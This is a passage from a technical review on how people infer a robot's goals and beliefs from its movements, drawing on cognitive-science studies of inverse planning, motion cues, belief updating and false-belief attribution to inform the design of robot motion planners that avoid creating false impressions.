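The second and third rows are the informative ones. A watcher who already knew the shorter route learns nothing from the drawing, and a watcher who missed that route can't use the fact that the robot would have found it. Many people would probably fall between these two cases.

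An experimenter could test the updating itself by also asking each participant which way the robot would go given each possible goal, then applying Bayes' rule to her predictions. If her judgment of the robot's goal matches the result, her updating is Bayesian, even if she is wrong about how the robot plans. Zhang and colleagues ran a partial version of this test by having the same people solve puzzles and then judge another player's goal, but people may expect others to solve a puzzle differently from how they solve it themselves. Neither Nakahashi and Yamada nor Alanqary and colleagues varied what people knew about the available routes or the actor's ability.

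All of these experiments used simple figures on a screen. If people assume that a real robot computes perfect routes, as they might with a navigation app, the actor's planning limits would matter less for robots, but the observer's limits would matter just as much.

The robot has to plan without knowing whether the watcher overlooked the shorter route or thinks that the robot did. She expects it at the orange door either way, so if the planner calculates a probability of 0.05 for that belief, its estimate is too low. The right remedy depends on the reason, because telling people how well the robot plans helps only those who had underestimated it, while marking the possible routes on the floor helps only those who hadn't seen them. A robot that can do neither could choose a path that stays within its limit under both explanations. In the example, that might mean starting with a part that can't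 be used for an orange key, even if the walk is longer.

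## Visible cues and body movement as shortcuts

A watcher may guess the robot's goal without thinking about plans, using only where its hand is heading, how close it is to each cup or how fast it is moving. This matters to a planner only when such shortcuts and inverse planning lead to different guesses.

### When heading is enough

If nothing is in the way, the extra-cost formula itself amounts to a rule about heading. Suppose the hand moves a short distance at an angle θ to the straight line toward a cup. It gets closer to the cup by that distance times cos θ, so the extra cost for the cup rises by the distance times (1 − cos θ). The log-odds for cup A over cup B therefore change by

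β × distance moved × (cos θ for A − cos θ for B)

With a β of 5 per meter, moving the hand 10 cm straight toward A, at right angles to the direction of B, adds about 0.5 to the log odds that the goal is A rather than B. A watcher who kept a running total based on the hand's direction would reach the same belief as one who compared whole routes.

If both cups are equally far from the start, the hand's distance from each cup predicts the goal as well as the formula does. In the two-cup example, the hand was 0.7 m from A and 1.1 m from B. If a cup's probability falls off exponentially with its distance from the hand, at the same rate of 5 per meter, P(A) is 0.88, as in the formula.

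A good model fit in an open scene is therefore weak evidence that people think about plans. Baker and colleagues found better evidence using a wall with a gap. The gap changed people's ratings, and no rule based only on the alien's movements and the positions of the goals could explain that change.

### Eighteen objects on a table

*Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains by inverse planning* (Qian, Kryven and colleagues, 2021) tested shortcuts on real reaching movements. The researchers filmed two actors picking up one of 18 objects in a three-by-six grid on a table. The actor stood behind the table, sat at one end of it, or had to get past a transparent barrier across the middle. The researchers blurred the actors' faces so that viewers couldn't follow their gaze. They also turned the recordings into animations of a simple figure.

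In the first experiment, 30 people watched the films and 50 watched the animations. Each video stopped after 20, 35, 50, 65 or 80 percent of its length, and the viewer clicked on the object she thought the actor wanted. Random guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time.

Qian and colleagues compared these guesses with four rules. The table describes each rule and what it predicts when the actor reaches over the barrier for an object on the far side.

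| Rule | How it finds the target | Reach over the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Body simulation | Simulates an efficient reach to every object and compares each with the wrist's actual movement | Correct as soon as the arm starts to lift |
| Curve | Extends the wrist's recent path as a parabola | Correct only after the hand has passed over the barrier |
| Straight line | Extends the wrist's recent path as a straight line | Points up into the air while the arm is lifting |
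| Distance | Favors the objects closest to the wrist | Favors objects on the near side until the hand has crossed |

The entries for body simulation and the curve are Qian and colleagues' results for one such reach. The other two entries follow from how the rules work. Only body simulation involves inverse planning, using a jointed skeleton that saves energy, avoids collisions and keeps its balance.

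When the actor was standing, body simulation predicted people's guesses early in the reach slightly better than the other rules did. The other rules improved as the hand approached its target. In a second experiment, with 30 people and more accurately placed objects, body simulation again had a small early advantage, including in scenes with the barrier.

With 18 objects, hardly anyone can guess the target early, when the rules' predictions differ most. In the third experiment, another 30 people therefore saw only the target and two to six other objects that weren't next to it. In the barrier scenes, after 35 and 45 percent of the video, body simulation predicted most individuals' guesses better than the curve did.

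Qian and colleagues suggest that people simulate the body when they have to and save effort by using simpler rules once the hand is close. That is plausible, but the late results are weak evidence for a switch. Near the end of a reach, all the rules tend to predict the same object, so small errors in the simulation can determine which rule fits best. The simulated skeleton couldn't stretch or stand on tiptoe, as the actors sometimes did, and its torso slid along on a platform because simulating walking took too much computation. The early results around the barrier are more informative because the rules make different predictions there.

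### A barrier and a glass screen

A different arrangement of the two cups maximizes the disagreement. Cup A is 0.8 m straight ahead of the robot's hand, and cup B is 0.6 m to the right of A. A barrier crosses the table 0.4 m ahead of the hand, from the left edge to 0.3 m right of the direct line to A. A glass screen stands just to the left of B and runs from the far edge of the table back to the level of the hand's starting point. Both obstacles are too tall to reach over. To get to B, the hand would have to move 0.6 m to the right, around the near end of the screen, and then 0.8 m forward.

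The robot wants A, so it moves 0.5 m diagonally to the right-hand end of the barrier. This movement points exactly at B.

From the end of the barrier, A is another 0.5 m away. The whole route is 1.0 m, the shortest possible, so the extra distance for A is zero. To reach B from there, the hand would have to go 0.5 m back to the near end of the screen and then 0.8 m forward, for a total of 1.8 m, which is 0.4 m more than the shortest route of 1.4 m. With equal priors and a β of 5 per meter, the formula gives B a probability of 0.12, so the planner meets both the level limit of 0.25 and the rank limit.

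The straight-line rule gives nearly the opposite answer. The line through the hand's path hits B and misses A by 0.48 m. If the probability falls off with the size of the miss at the same rate of 5 per meter, B gets 0.92. The distance rule gives both cups the same probability, because each is 0.5 m from the hand.

Someone who compares routes could also get this wrong if she didn't notice the glass. She would judge the path equally efficient for both cups and give each a probability of 0.5. A confident "B" would suggest that she was going by heading.

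Qian and colleagues' results and the wall with a gap suggest that many people would take both obstacles into account, but nobody seems to have tested this arrangement. A watcher who is busy with something else may not work out the routes. The robot can guard against this by going straight ahead to the barrier, along it to its end and then on to A, which adds 0.2 m to its path. The first part of this route points at A, and the second passes equally close to both cups. But the formula gives B the same 0.12 at the end of the barrier on either route, so a planner that uses only the formula would not favor the longer one.

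### Looking for a chase

The direction a shape moves in has an especially clear effect on whether people see it as chasing another. *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception* measures this effect with a method that Gao, Newman and Scholl introduced in 2009. At every step, a pursuing "wolf" may stray from the direct line to its "sheep" by up to a set angle. If that limit is 0 degrees, the wolf always heads straight for the sheep, and if it is above 90 degrees, the wolf sometimes moves away. The limit strongly affects how well people detect the chase.

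The result fits inverse planning too, since a wolf that keeps wandering off is probably not chasing anything. A later experiment by Gao and colleagues separated the direction a shape faces from the direction it moves. *Perceived displacement explains wolfpack effect* describes how participants steered a green circle away from a white circle that was chasing it, among six other white circles and seven white darts. People did worse when the darts pointed at the green circle than when they pointed at right angles to it. According to *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, darts that point at a dot seem to interact with it even though they move at random.

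This looks like a pure shortcut, because the darts' movements give no reason to think they want anything. However, *Perceived displacement explains wolfpack effect* attributes the result to a shift in where people see the darts, which wouldn't require people to attribute a goal to them. It would still be sensible to check what a robot with a visible front is facing as well as where it is going.

People don't detect chases effortlessly. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, each additional object on the screen slowed the search for a chase twice as much as it slowed the search for objects of the same color. In *Pursuit tracks chase*, Šimkovic and Träuble (2015) recorded the eye movements of four people looking for two chasing rings among twelve others. The participants mostly looked for pairs of rings moving one behind the other in the same direction, 3.5 to 3.8 degrees of visual angle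 apart. The sample is very small, but this pattern is much simpler than a plan. If people use it outside the laboratory, a delivery robot that happens to be going the same way as a pedestrian could seem to be following her.

As Ji, Ward and Green (2023) note in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, studies often use a "heat-seeking" wolf, which always heads for the sheep's current position. A wolf that planned ahead would aim for where the sheep was going. So even if people detect heat-seeking wolves well, that doesn't show that they expect efficient pursuit.

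### Friend or foe without a plan

In *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, Malik and Isik (2023) built a model that classifies social interactions without any planning. They used 500 animations in which two shapes with eyes move around a walled area and push objects. They analyzed ratings from 308 people, who judged whether the shapes were friendly, neutral or adversarial.

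Malik and Isik's neural network, SocialGNN, receives the position, velocity, direction and size of everything that moves, and which things are touching, but no information about goals. They trained it on people's ratings and compared it with SIMPLE, an inverse-planning model. SIMPLE proposes goals and a relationship for the two shapes, simulates what they would do, and compares the simulation with the video.

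SocialGNN predicted the most common rating better than SIMPLE on new videos of the familiar kind. SIMPLE did better on 100 videos with unfamiliar layouts and goals, but needed thousands of times as much computing power. Malik and Isik also compared which videos the models and people treated as similar. On the unfamiliar videos, each model's similarity pattern had a correlation of 0.51 with people's, and each explained part of the human pattern that the other did not.

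The comparison favors SocialGNN in one respect, since it learned from human ratings and SIMPLE did not. SIMPLE combines planning with a trained visual model, which first shortlists likely goals so that SIMPLE doesn't have to simulate every possibility. People could combine the two methods in the same way.

Raters also often misjudged the shapes. In 296 of the videos, the simulator had given the shapes neutral goals, such as moving an object somewhere, but the most common rating was "friendly" for 80 of these and "adversarial" for 120. Two robots working independently in the same room might similarly look as if they were cooperating or deliberately getting in each other's way.

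#### The reply from inverse planning

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, by SIMPLE's developers, used the same kind of animation but also asked about goals. The 200 participants judged what each shape wanted and how the two shapes were related, and 20 people rated each of the 100 videos. SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. The correlations were below 0.6 for a version of SocialGNN also trained to predict goals, for Gemini 2.5 Pro (a 2025 model from Google), and for inverse planning without physics.

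The models differed most when two shapes tried to drag the same object to different places. The shapes were touching the object and moving together, which SocialGNN often misclassified as cooperation. It classified none of the relationships in these videos correctly, while SIMPLE classified 91 percent correctly. But SIMPLE identified only 59 percent of the goals in these videos, while people identified 76 percent.

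Visual relations may often be enough to tell friends from enemies, but they were much less useful for inferring each shape's goal. The results on goals matter more for an honest planner, because it limits beliefs about goals.

The brain-imaging study *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* (Malik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people use both methods. The researchers scanned 25 people as they watched 10-second animations. SocialGNN and SIMPLE each explained some of the activity that the other didn't, both in a region involved in perceiving interactions and in a region involved in thinking about other minds. The researchers had expected SocialGNN to match the first region and SIMPLE to match the second. In an exploratory analysis, SocialGNN's match was strongest in the early and middle parts of the videos, while SIMPLE's grew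 toward the end.

Qian and colleagues found the opposite order, with simulation more useful early and shortcuts more useful late. The tasks may explain the difference. A reach gets easier to read as the hand approaches its target, while a social scene gives people more to interpret as it continues. A planner therefore can't rely on watchers always starting with cues and moving on to plans.

#### A block that rights itself

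Before collecting any data, Shah and colleagues chose the shortcuts they would compare with their model of block-building. One shortcut predicted that a builder's goal was the structure whose blocks had the least distance left to travel. Another predicted that the first action would be the option that left the fewest blocks to move.

Some scenes show why the full model, which includes gravity, did better. In one, removing a yellow block lets a leaning black block tip upright into its final position. People slightly preferred the explanation that the builder had picked up only the yellow block. When the black block leaned too far to right itself, they strongly preferred the explanation that the builder had picked up both blocks at once. The change in tilt barely affects how far the blocks have to travel, but it makes a big difference to the plan.

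In the obstacle-course experiment, seven pairs of courses differed only in whether some platforms were wood or stone. People rated the wooden courses as harder on average, and so did the full model, because the lighter wooden platforms tip more easily. A planner without physics did not distinguish between the two versions.

Some of the shortcuts were weak competitors. When people judged whether a builder had used one hand or two, the shortcut predicted "one" if a single block had moved and "two" otherwise, so it couldn't match their intermediate ratings. The experiments are good evidence that people take physical consequences into account, but they don't rule out better shortcuts.

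### What people pick up from a reach

Small differences in a movement can reveal what someone intends to do next. For *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (2016), Cavallo, Koul and colleagues filmed 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a glass. They measured 16 features at ten points during each reach. Taken together, the features differed significantly between the two intentions.

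Observers may not be able to see these differences. The neuroscientist Cristina Becchio, who co-wrote the paper, and her colleagues developed a way to separate the information in a movement from the information people use. *Kinematic priming of action predictions* describes two statistical models based on the same measurements. An encoding model estimates how much a movement reveals about the actor's intention. A readout model gives each feature of the movement a weight to predict whether a particular observer will answer "pour" or "drink". Comparing these weights with those of the encoding model shows whether the observer relies on the informative features. In this study, observers used most but not all of the available information.

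Other results are less consistent. In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, people correctly classified 74 percent of reaches to drink and 73 percent of reaches to pour, where chance was 50 percent. But according to *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, observers couldn't predict the intentions from Cavallo and colleagues' full set of movements. That paper also notes that most such studies show a close-up of the arm from the side, and reports that adults didn't distinguish the intentions in more natural scenes.

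A robot designer who relies on an ideal observer model could easily overestimate what people will infer from a robot's movements. If a robot opens its gripper slightly earlier when it is going to pour, an ideal observer could infer its intention perfectly, while a person across the kitchen might notice nothing. To find out whether people use the cue, the designer would have to fit a readout model to the judgments of people watching that robot from a realistic position.

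People may also pay more attention to the object than to the movement. Nicholson, Roser and Bach (2017) point out in *Understanding the Goals of Everyday Instrumental Actions* that posting a letter and putting a card into a cash machine involve almost the same movement. They scanned the brains of 14 people watching 48 everyday actions. When people attended to the actions' goals, their brain activity overlapped with object-related activity but not with movement-related activity. Movement-related regions became more active when the goal was unclear or the action unfamiliar. This is indirect evidence from a small group, but it suggests that people can infer a good deal about a robot's goal from the kettle it is holding, before it moves.

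### A detour that looks smaller than it was

Expecting an efficient movement can also change where people report seeing the hand. *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception* (McDonough and Bach, 2023) is a preregistered online replication of a study by Hudson and colleagues. The analysis included 133 people, who watched clips of an arm reaching for an object. The hand vanished partway, and participants clicked where they had last seen the tip of the index finger.

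The hand moved either straight or in an arch, with or without an obstacle in the way. The researchers made the inefficient reaches by digitally adding or removing the obstacle, so the hand's movement was identical in both versions. People's reports shifted toward the efficient path. On average, they placed an arched reach 4.9 pixels lower when there was nothing to reach over, and a straight reach 2.5 pixels higher when an obstacle was in its way.

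The bias appeared even when people had no other task. It was largest among those who had to decide beforehand whether the hand should go straight or over, so watching more thoughtfully doesn't seem to protect against it. People clicked after the hand had disappeared, so the bias could be partly in memory. This makes little difference to a planner, because the watcher is wrong about the hand's position either way.

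A robot that swings wide to show its goal moves inefficiently through open space, so the watcher may remember the swing as narrower than it was. In the original two-cup example, a straight reach toward A gives B a probability of 0.22, and the wide swing lowers it to 0.12. If the watcher remembers the hand halfway between these two positions, the probability of B is 0.15. Even with an error this large, the wide swing shows the goal more clearly than a straight reach, and the errors in the experiment were only a few pixels.

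Small detours are riskier. If the level limit is 0.15 and the planner minimizes wasted movement, it will choose a swing that lowers the watcher's probability of B only to 0.15, so even a slight flattening will push that probability over the limit. The planner can allow for this by aiming for a probability below the limit.

The bias could be worse for a watcher who expects the wrong cup. McDonough and Bach cite an experiment in which hearing an actor's stated goal, to take an object or leave it, shifted where people saw the hand. Someone who expects the robot to fetch B might also see its hand closer to the path toward B than it really is. Her expectation would then affect her inference twice, through her prior and through where she sees the hand. An observer model that starts from her prior but uses the hand's true position would miss the second effect. However, none of these experiments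 involved watching a robot, and the bias may be weaker for people who don't expect robots to move efficiently.

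## How judgments change as evidence arrives

A watcher can consider the right goals, start from sensible priors, know how the robot plans and see its hand clearly, and still reach the wrong belief because she combines all this badly. Bayes' rule multiplies her prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the movement under one goal divided by its probability under the other. In 1980 the economist David Grether added two exponents that measure how far people depart from it:

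posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

When a = b = 1, this is Bayes' rule. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, names the other cases. If a is below 1, the watcher neglects her prior. She under-reacts to the evidence if b is below 1 and over-reacts if b is above 1. In log-odds form, the exponents become multipliers.

The wide reach toward cup A adds 2 to the log-odds for A. The table shows how probable different watchers would then consider B, the wrong cup.

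| Watcher | a | b | P(B) from equal priors | P(B) if she first gave B 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Neglects her prior | 0.5 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Under-reacts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Over-reacts | 1 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Neglects and under-reacts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Neglecting the prior helps here because the prior was misleading. It would make her judgment less accurate if she had correctly expected the robot to go to A and it then had to swerve toward B on the way.

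Kobayashi also describes another kind of under-reaction, where people stop partway between their prior and the Bayesian posterior. Someone who starts at 0.5 and goes only halfway to the posterior can't assign cup B a probability below 0.25 after one update, however clear the movement is. Under Grether's rule, a clear enough movement always makes up for under-reaction. So a planner can't predict whether a wider swing would help from the fact that people under-react alone.

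### Cards and basketball

Most evidence on how people update their beliefs comes from experiments with chips or cards, where researchers can calculate the correct answer. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, cite a 2019 survey by Daniel Benjamin that includes 500 experimental treatment blocks from 21 papers. Benjamin concluded that under-reaction is "by far the dominant direction of bias", and that it is worse when signals are more informative. But when people in these experiments saw a single signal, it pointed to the right answer at least 60 percent of the time. Augenblick and colleagues suspected that people would over-react to weaker signals.

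In one experiment, 500 people learned that a green deck had more spades than diamonds and a purple deck had the proportions reversed. A computer picked a deck at random and showed a card from it, and participants estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. The share of the more common suit ranged from barely over half to 95 percent. Nearly everyone adjusted their estimates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. They treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong as it was. Overreaction changed to underreaction when the more common suit made up about 64 percent of the deck.

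So b isn't a single number. If strength is the size of the log-odds that a signal justifies, the curve that best fitted the answers was

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people know which way a signal points but only roughly how strong it is, so they adjust their estimate of its strength toward a middling value. This is reasonable when the estimate is rough, and a Bayesian would do it too. The bias was smaller in later rounds and among people who did better on a short reasoning test.

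In a follow-up with another 500 people, the prior probability of the green deck was one half, one third or one quarter. People neglected the prior only slightly, with an average a of 0.98, and only when the signals were strong.

In the third study, which is closer to watching events unfold, another 500 people, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chance of winning, then estimated it again after a further play, such as a scored basket. Compared with a statistical benchmark, they over-reacted in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence about the result, and under-reacted in the fourth, when it is strong evidence. Prices in a betting market covering about 260,000 sporting events showed the same pattern.

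#### What the card curve would mean for a reach

Suppose people interpret a reach the way those participants interpreted cards. When the hand moves half a meter straight toward A, the standard model gives B a probability of 0.22, which meets a level limit of 0.25. According to the curve, people would give B 0.26, which exceeds the limit. The wide swing would still meet it, with people giving B 0.18 instead of the model's 0.12. A planner could allow for this difference by aiming to keep B's probability at 0.21 or less under its own model.

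That calculation treats the whole reach as one signal. If the watcher instead updates after each of ten equal pieces of the straight reach, each piece is a weak signal and she over-reacts to it, so her probability for B falls to 0.14. The same movement and curve can therefore produce errors in opposite directions, depending on how she divides up the movement.

There is some evidence against the ten-piece version. Augenblick and colleagues found that several cards together shifted people's judgments less than one card of the same total strength. The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts over-reaction in complex environments. A kitchen is more complex than two decks of cards, so it would be risky to assume even the direction of the error without testing people on movements.

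### From cards to movement

None of those participants watched anyone move. Zhang and colleagues don't report b for observed actions, but their Sokoban study allows a rough estimate. When participants solved the puzzles themselves, 88 percent of their choices at the key step matched the target they had been given. If they expected the same of another player, a move toward one target should have shifted their log-odds by about 2. Their average ratings shifted by 1.2 when the player moved toward the reachable target and by 1.4 when the player moved toward the other. This makes b about 0.65, which looks like under-reaction.

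The estimate has weaknesses. The ratings came from a six-point scale, and averaging over people can hide strong opinions in both directions. The estimate also depends on what participants expected of other players. If they thought others would make the matching choice only 79 percent of the time, the same ratings would agree with Bayes' rule.

Chambon and colleagues tested how people combine prior expectations with observed movement, but each participant gave one answer per clip, and longer clips only continued the same movement further, so the experiment can't show whether early evidence counts for more than late evidence. It does suggest that expectations about an actor take time to form. In the first experiment, people kept getting faster at recognizing the most common action until the eighth block, by which time they had seen over 120 nearly complete clips. Some of this improvement may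 be practice. Still, a planner that sets the watcher's prior from the robot's full record may overestimate how much she has learned from it.

### A cautious watcher or an unreliable robot

With Grether's exponents added, the extra-cost formula for two cups becomes

log-odds for A = a × prior log-odds + b × β × (extra cost for B − extra cost for A)

The numbers b and β appear only as a product, which is why under-reaction and a low β looked the same in the original two-cup example. With equal priors, they look the same on every path, so showing the watcher more paths doesn't distinguish them. Varying the priors makes it possible to determine a, but still only the product of b and β. Kobayashi cites a more general result by Bohren and Hauser, that many non-Bayesian rules produce the same beliefs as Bayes' rule applied to a wrong model of the world.

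To separate b from β, the experimenter could tell the watcher that the robot wants cup A and can take either the direct route or one that is 0.2 m longer, then ask how often it will take the longer one. A watcher who assumes a β of 5 should say about 27 times in 100, and one who assumes a β of 1.25 should say about 44. The experimenter can then put the β implied by the watcher's answer into the formula and check whether it accounts for the watcher's judgments about goals. If those judgments still change less than the formula predicts, the watcher is under-reacting to the evidence.

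In 1968, Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 students to judge which of two urns a sample came from, and to estimate how likely each urn was to produce each possible sample. The students seemed to under-react to the samples, but their judgments were close to what Bayes' rule gives when applied to their own estimates, so most of the error was in their beliefs about what samples each urn would produce. This explanation works less well when the evidence is a single card, because participants know how many cards of each suit are in the deck.

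How people respond to evidence also depends on what they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people under-react when they infer a hidden state but over-react when they use the same signals to revise a forecast of future outcomes. A watcher who has seen part of a reach could therefore under-react if asked to infer the goal, but over-react if asked where the hand will go next. It is safer to tell her the goal and ask about the route before the movement begins.

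A planner that communicates only through reaches can fit the product of b and β without estimating each one separately. It needs separate estimates if it is meant to change the watcher's mind in some other way. For example, showing her that the robot rarely wanders would help if she had assumed a low β, but not if she just reacts too little to what she sees.

### When the first impression is wrong

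Suppose a jug forces the robot to start its reach for cup A by moving toward B. The first part of the movement changes the log-odds for A by −1, and the rest changes them by +3. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88 for A. An observer who halves the later evidence gets log-odds of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, or a probability of 0.62. An observer who halves the earlier evidence gets −0.5 + 3 = 2.5, or a probability of 0.92.

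The planned movement is meant to correct the early false impression, and it does for two of these three observers. The observer who holds on to her first impression still gives B a probability of 0.38, above the level limit of 0.25. The robot's hand would have to end up 0.64 m closer to A than to B to bring her under that limit, compared with 0.22 m for the Bayesian observer. The rank limit is easier to meet by the end of the movement, since all three observers consider A more likely.

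*Learning about causal relations that change over time* defines a primacy effect as a stronger influence of early information, and a recency effect as a stronger influence of late information. In the usual test, the evidence points one way in the first half of the experiment and the other way in the second half, so that it balances out overall. Any preference left at the end is an order effect. People judge someone more favorably if they hear about good traits before bad ones, which is a primacy effect. But in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, participants who read stories gave more punishment when they learned of the intention to harm at the end, which is a recency effect.

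Studies of observed actions also give mixed results on whether early or recent evidence has more influence. Baker and colleagues' changing-goal model, which discounts older evidence, best predicted people's judgments of the aliens' goals in the maze. In the word-spelling game, however, people were slow to give up words that the first few blocks had suggested. This difference could be because the maze always showed all three goals, while players of the word game had to think of the right word before they could switch to it. If so, people will find it hardest to abandon a first impression when they haven't thought of the true goal.

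None of these experiments isolates the effect of the order in which evidence arrives during a reach. An experimenter could test this by showing observers two paths of equal length that end at the same point, one bending toward B early and the other late. The extra-cost formula predicts the same final belief for both paths, so any difference in observers' final judgments would be evidence against it.

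#### Is it a mistake to favor recent evidence?

A Bayesian can reply that older evidence should count for less if goals can change. With the γ of 0.25 that fitted the first alien experiment, applied once between the two parts of the reach, a perfectly Bayesian observer gives A a probability of 0.91. The observer who halves the earlier evidence gives it 0.92, which is too close to tell apart in practice. The reply is convincing for people and animals, because they do change their minds. If a robot keeps one goal throughout a reach, the watcher is still wrong, but the error is in believing that the robot's goal might change rather than in the updating.

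Telling watchers that the robot can't change its goal partway would help separate these explanations. If they then weigh early and late movements equally, they were updating correctly all along. If they still favor the latest movement, the cause is probably something else, such as poor memory for earlier ones or neglect of the prior.

Neglect of the prior also produces a recency effect, because the belief after each step is the prior for the next. When a, the weight on the prior, is below 1, each new step shrinks the effect of everything before it. Kobayashi shows that under Grether's rule, a must be exactly 1 for the same evidence to lead to the same belief whether it arrives in one step or several. When a is below 1, a step that contains no information still moves belief toward even odds.

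A robot that pauses to plan could undo some of the effect of its earlier movement this way. Suppose the watcher has an a of 0.8 and sees the wide swing in four equal steps. She ends with a probability of 0.19 for cup B, within the limit. If the hand then hovers for four more steps, and she treats each as a new observation, the probability rises to 0.35. The extra-cost formula would leave it unchanged because the hand hasn't moved. Troutman and Shanteau found a small effect of this kind in 1977. Two beads drawn from a box raised people's average probability for that box to 69.9 percent, and a draw with no beads then lowered it to 66.9 percent.

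If watchers favor recent evidence (recency), the robot should make its goal clear again after a pause or a swerve. If they hold on to first impressions (primacy), it has to make its goal clear from its first movement, even if that means lifting its hand over the jug instead of going around it.

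## What people think an agent knows and can do

Most of the evidence so far concerns goals, and most of it rests on the assumption that the actor knows as much as the watcher. When the actor may know less, the watcher has to infer both the actor's goals and beliefs from the same movement.

### A truck that wasn't there

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used animations of a hungry student to test how people infer beliefs and desires from behavior. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) use two parking spots on campus. From his office, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, pauses, and goes back to the Korean one. People concluded that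 he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, even though it wasn't on the screen.

The model's actor sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and is Boltzmann-rational in choosing where to walk. For a single step, the observer calculates

P(beliefs, desires, sights | step) ∝ P(step | beliefs after looking, desires) × P(beliefs after looking | sights, earlier beliefs) × P(sights | scene) × prior

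The prior covers the student's earlier beliefs, his desires and the scene. The observer has to infer beliefs and desires together because either can explain the same walk. Suppose looking behind the building takes 2 units of effort. If Mexican food is worth 5 units more to him than Korean, the walk makes sense only if he thinks the chance of finding the Mexican truck is above 40 percent. If it is worth 20 units more, the threshold falls to 10 percent.

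In the first experiment, 16 people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. In the second, 176 people watched someone look for the best open food cart and judged where three carts they couldn't see must be. The table gives correlations between average ratings and four models. The last model uses only how far the actor moved toward each option, without any mental states.

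| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of unseen carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model predicted people's ratings of desires better than their ratings of beliefs, and for beliefs it did about as well as the motion cues. Much of what people said fits a simple rule, that someone who walks toward a place believes the thing he wants is there. Baker and colleagues point out that the cues' predictions mostly fell into two clusters with little variation inside each, so they missed finer differences. The researchers also had to fit the cues' weights to the ratings. The second experiment is stronger evidence for the full model, but its participants made judgments about the world, not directly about anyone's beliefs.

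The 0.91 for desires also overstates how well the model predicted people's ratings of individual scenes. The 73 scenes were variations on seven basic types, and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenes had no detectable relation to the desire ratings and only a weak one (0.28) to the belief ratings.

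Two features of the design made the task easier than watching a robot. Baker and colleagues left five scenes out of the analysis because the student's behavior in them wasn't rational. They also drew the student's field of view on the screen, so participants didn't have to guess what he could see.

### Knowing more than the actor

People can attribute their own knowledge or viewpoint to someone who lacks it, even when they know that person has seen less than they have. This is called an egocentric error. In an experiment published by Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr in 2003, participants moved objects around a set of shelves on instructions from a person on the other side. Each participant had hidden a roll of tape in a bag, so the other person didn't know about it. When that person asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette that both could see, participants often reached for the bag.

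Birch and Bloom found a similar error in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007). Their participants read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all the containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants who knew that the violin was in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look in it first at 34 percent. Those who knew only that the violin had moved said 23 percent.

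The effect is probably smaller than that. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) repeated the study seven times with larger samples and estimated the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. In the largest experiment, with about 300 people per group, the two averages were 22 and 17 percent. In two of the experiments, people who knew the violin was in a purple container also rated the red one slightly higher than people who didn't know where it was. Projecting their own knowledge onto Vicki wouldn't explain that, so Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt question whether the task measures egocentrism at all.

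Researchers still find a bias with other tasks. *A new paper and pencil task reveals adult false belief reasoning bias* (Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer, 2014) found one in adults by letting them answer on a continuous scale. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021) concludes that such errors persist throughout life. But a shift of five percentage points would break a level limit only if the planner was already close to it.

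#### A screen the robot can't see

Everyone who read the story about Vicki knew that she hadn't seen her sister move the violin. People watching a robot often don't know what it has seen, and if they assume it has seen what they have, their error can be much larger than the readers' error.

In a variant of the two-cup example, the robot wants cup B, and a clear glass screen blocks the direct way there. The robot's camera doesn't detect clear glass, so its map omits the screen, and the hand moves half a meter straight toward B and into a dead end. On that map, the modeled observer gives cup A, now the false goal, a probability of 0.22, and the planner meets both honesty limits.

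The watcher can see the glass screen and assumes that the robot can too. She thinks a robot that wanted B would have gone around the screen, so she treats this robot's path as a choice and infers that it probably wants A. Suppose the dead end adds 0.6 m to the shortest route around the screen to B, but only about 0.26 m to the route to A. With equal priors and a β of 5 per meter, she gives A a probability of 0.85. The planner can't predict her mistake because it has no information about the screen.

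A watcher who is less certain that the robot sees the glass would also learn about its eyesight from the movement. If she starts out 90 percent sure, the movement lowers that to 70 percent, and she gives A a probability of 0.66. If she starts at 50 percent, she gives A 0.35, which is still above a level limit of 0.25, although B now ranks first.

### What people think a robot perceives

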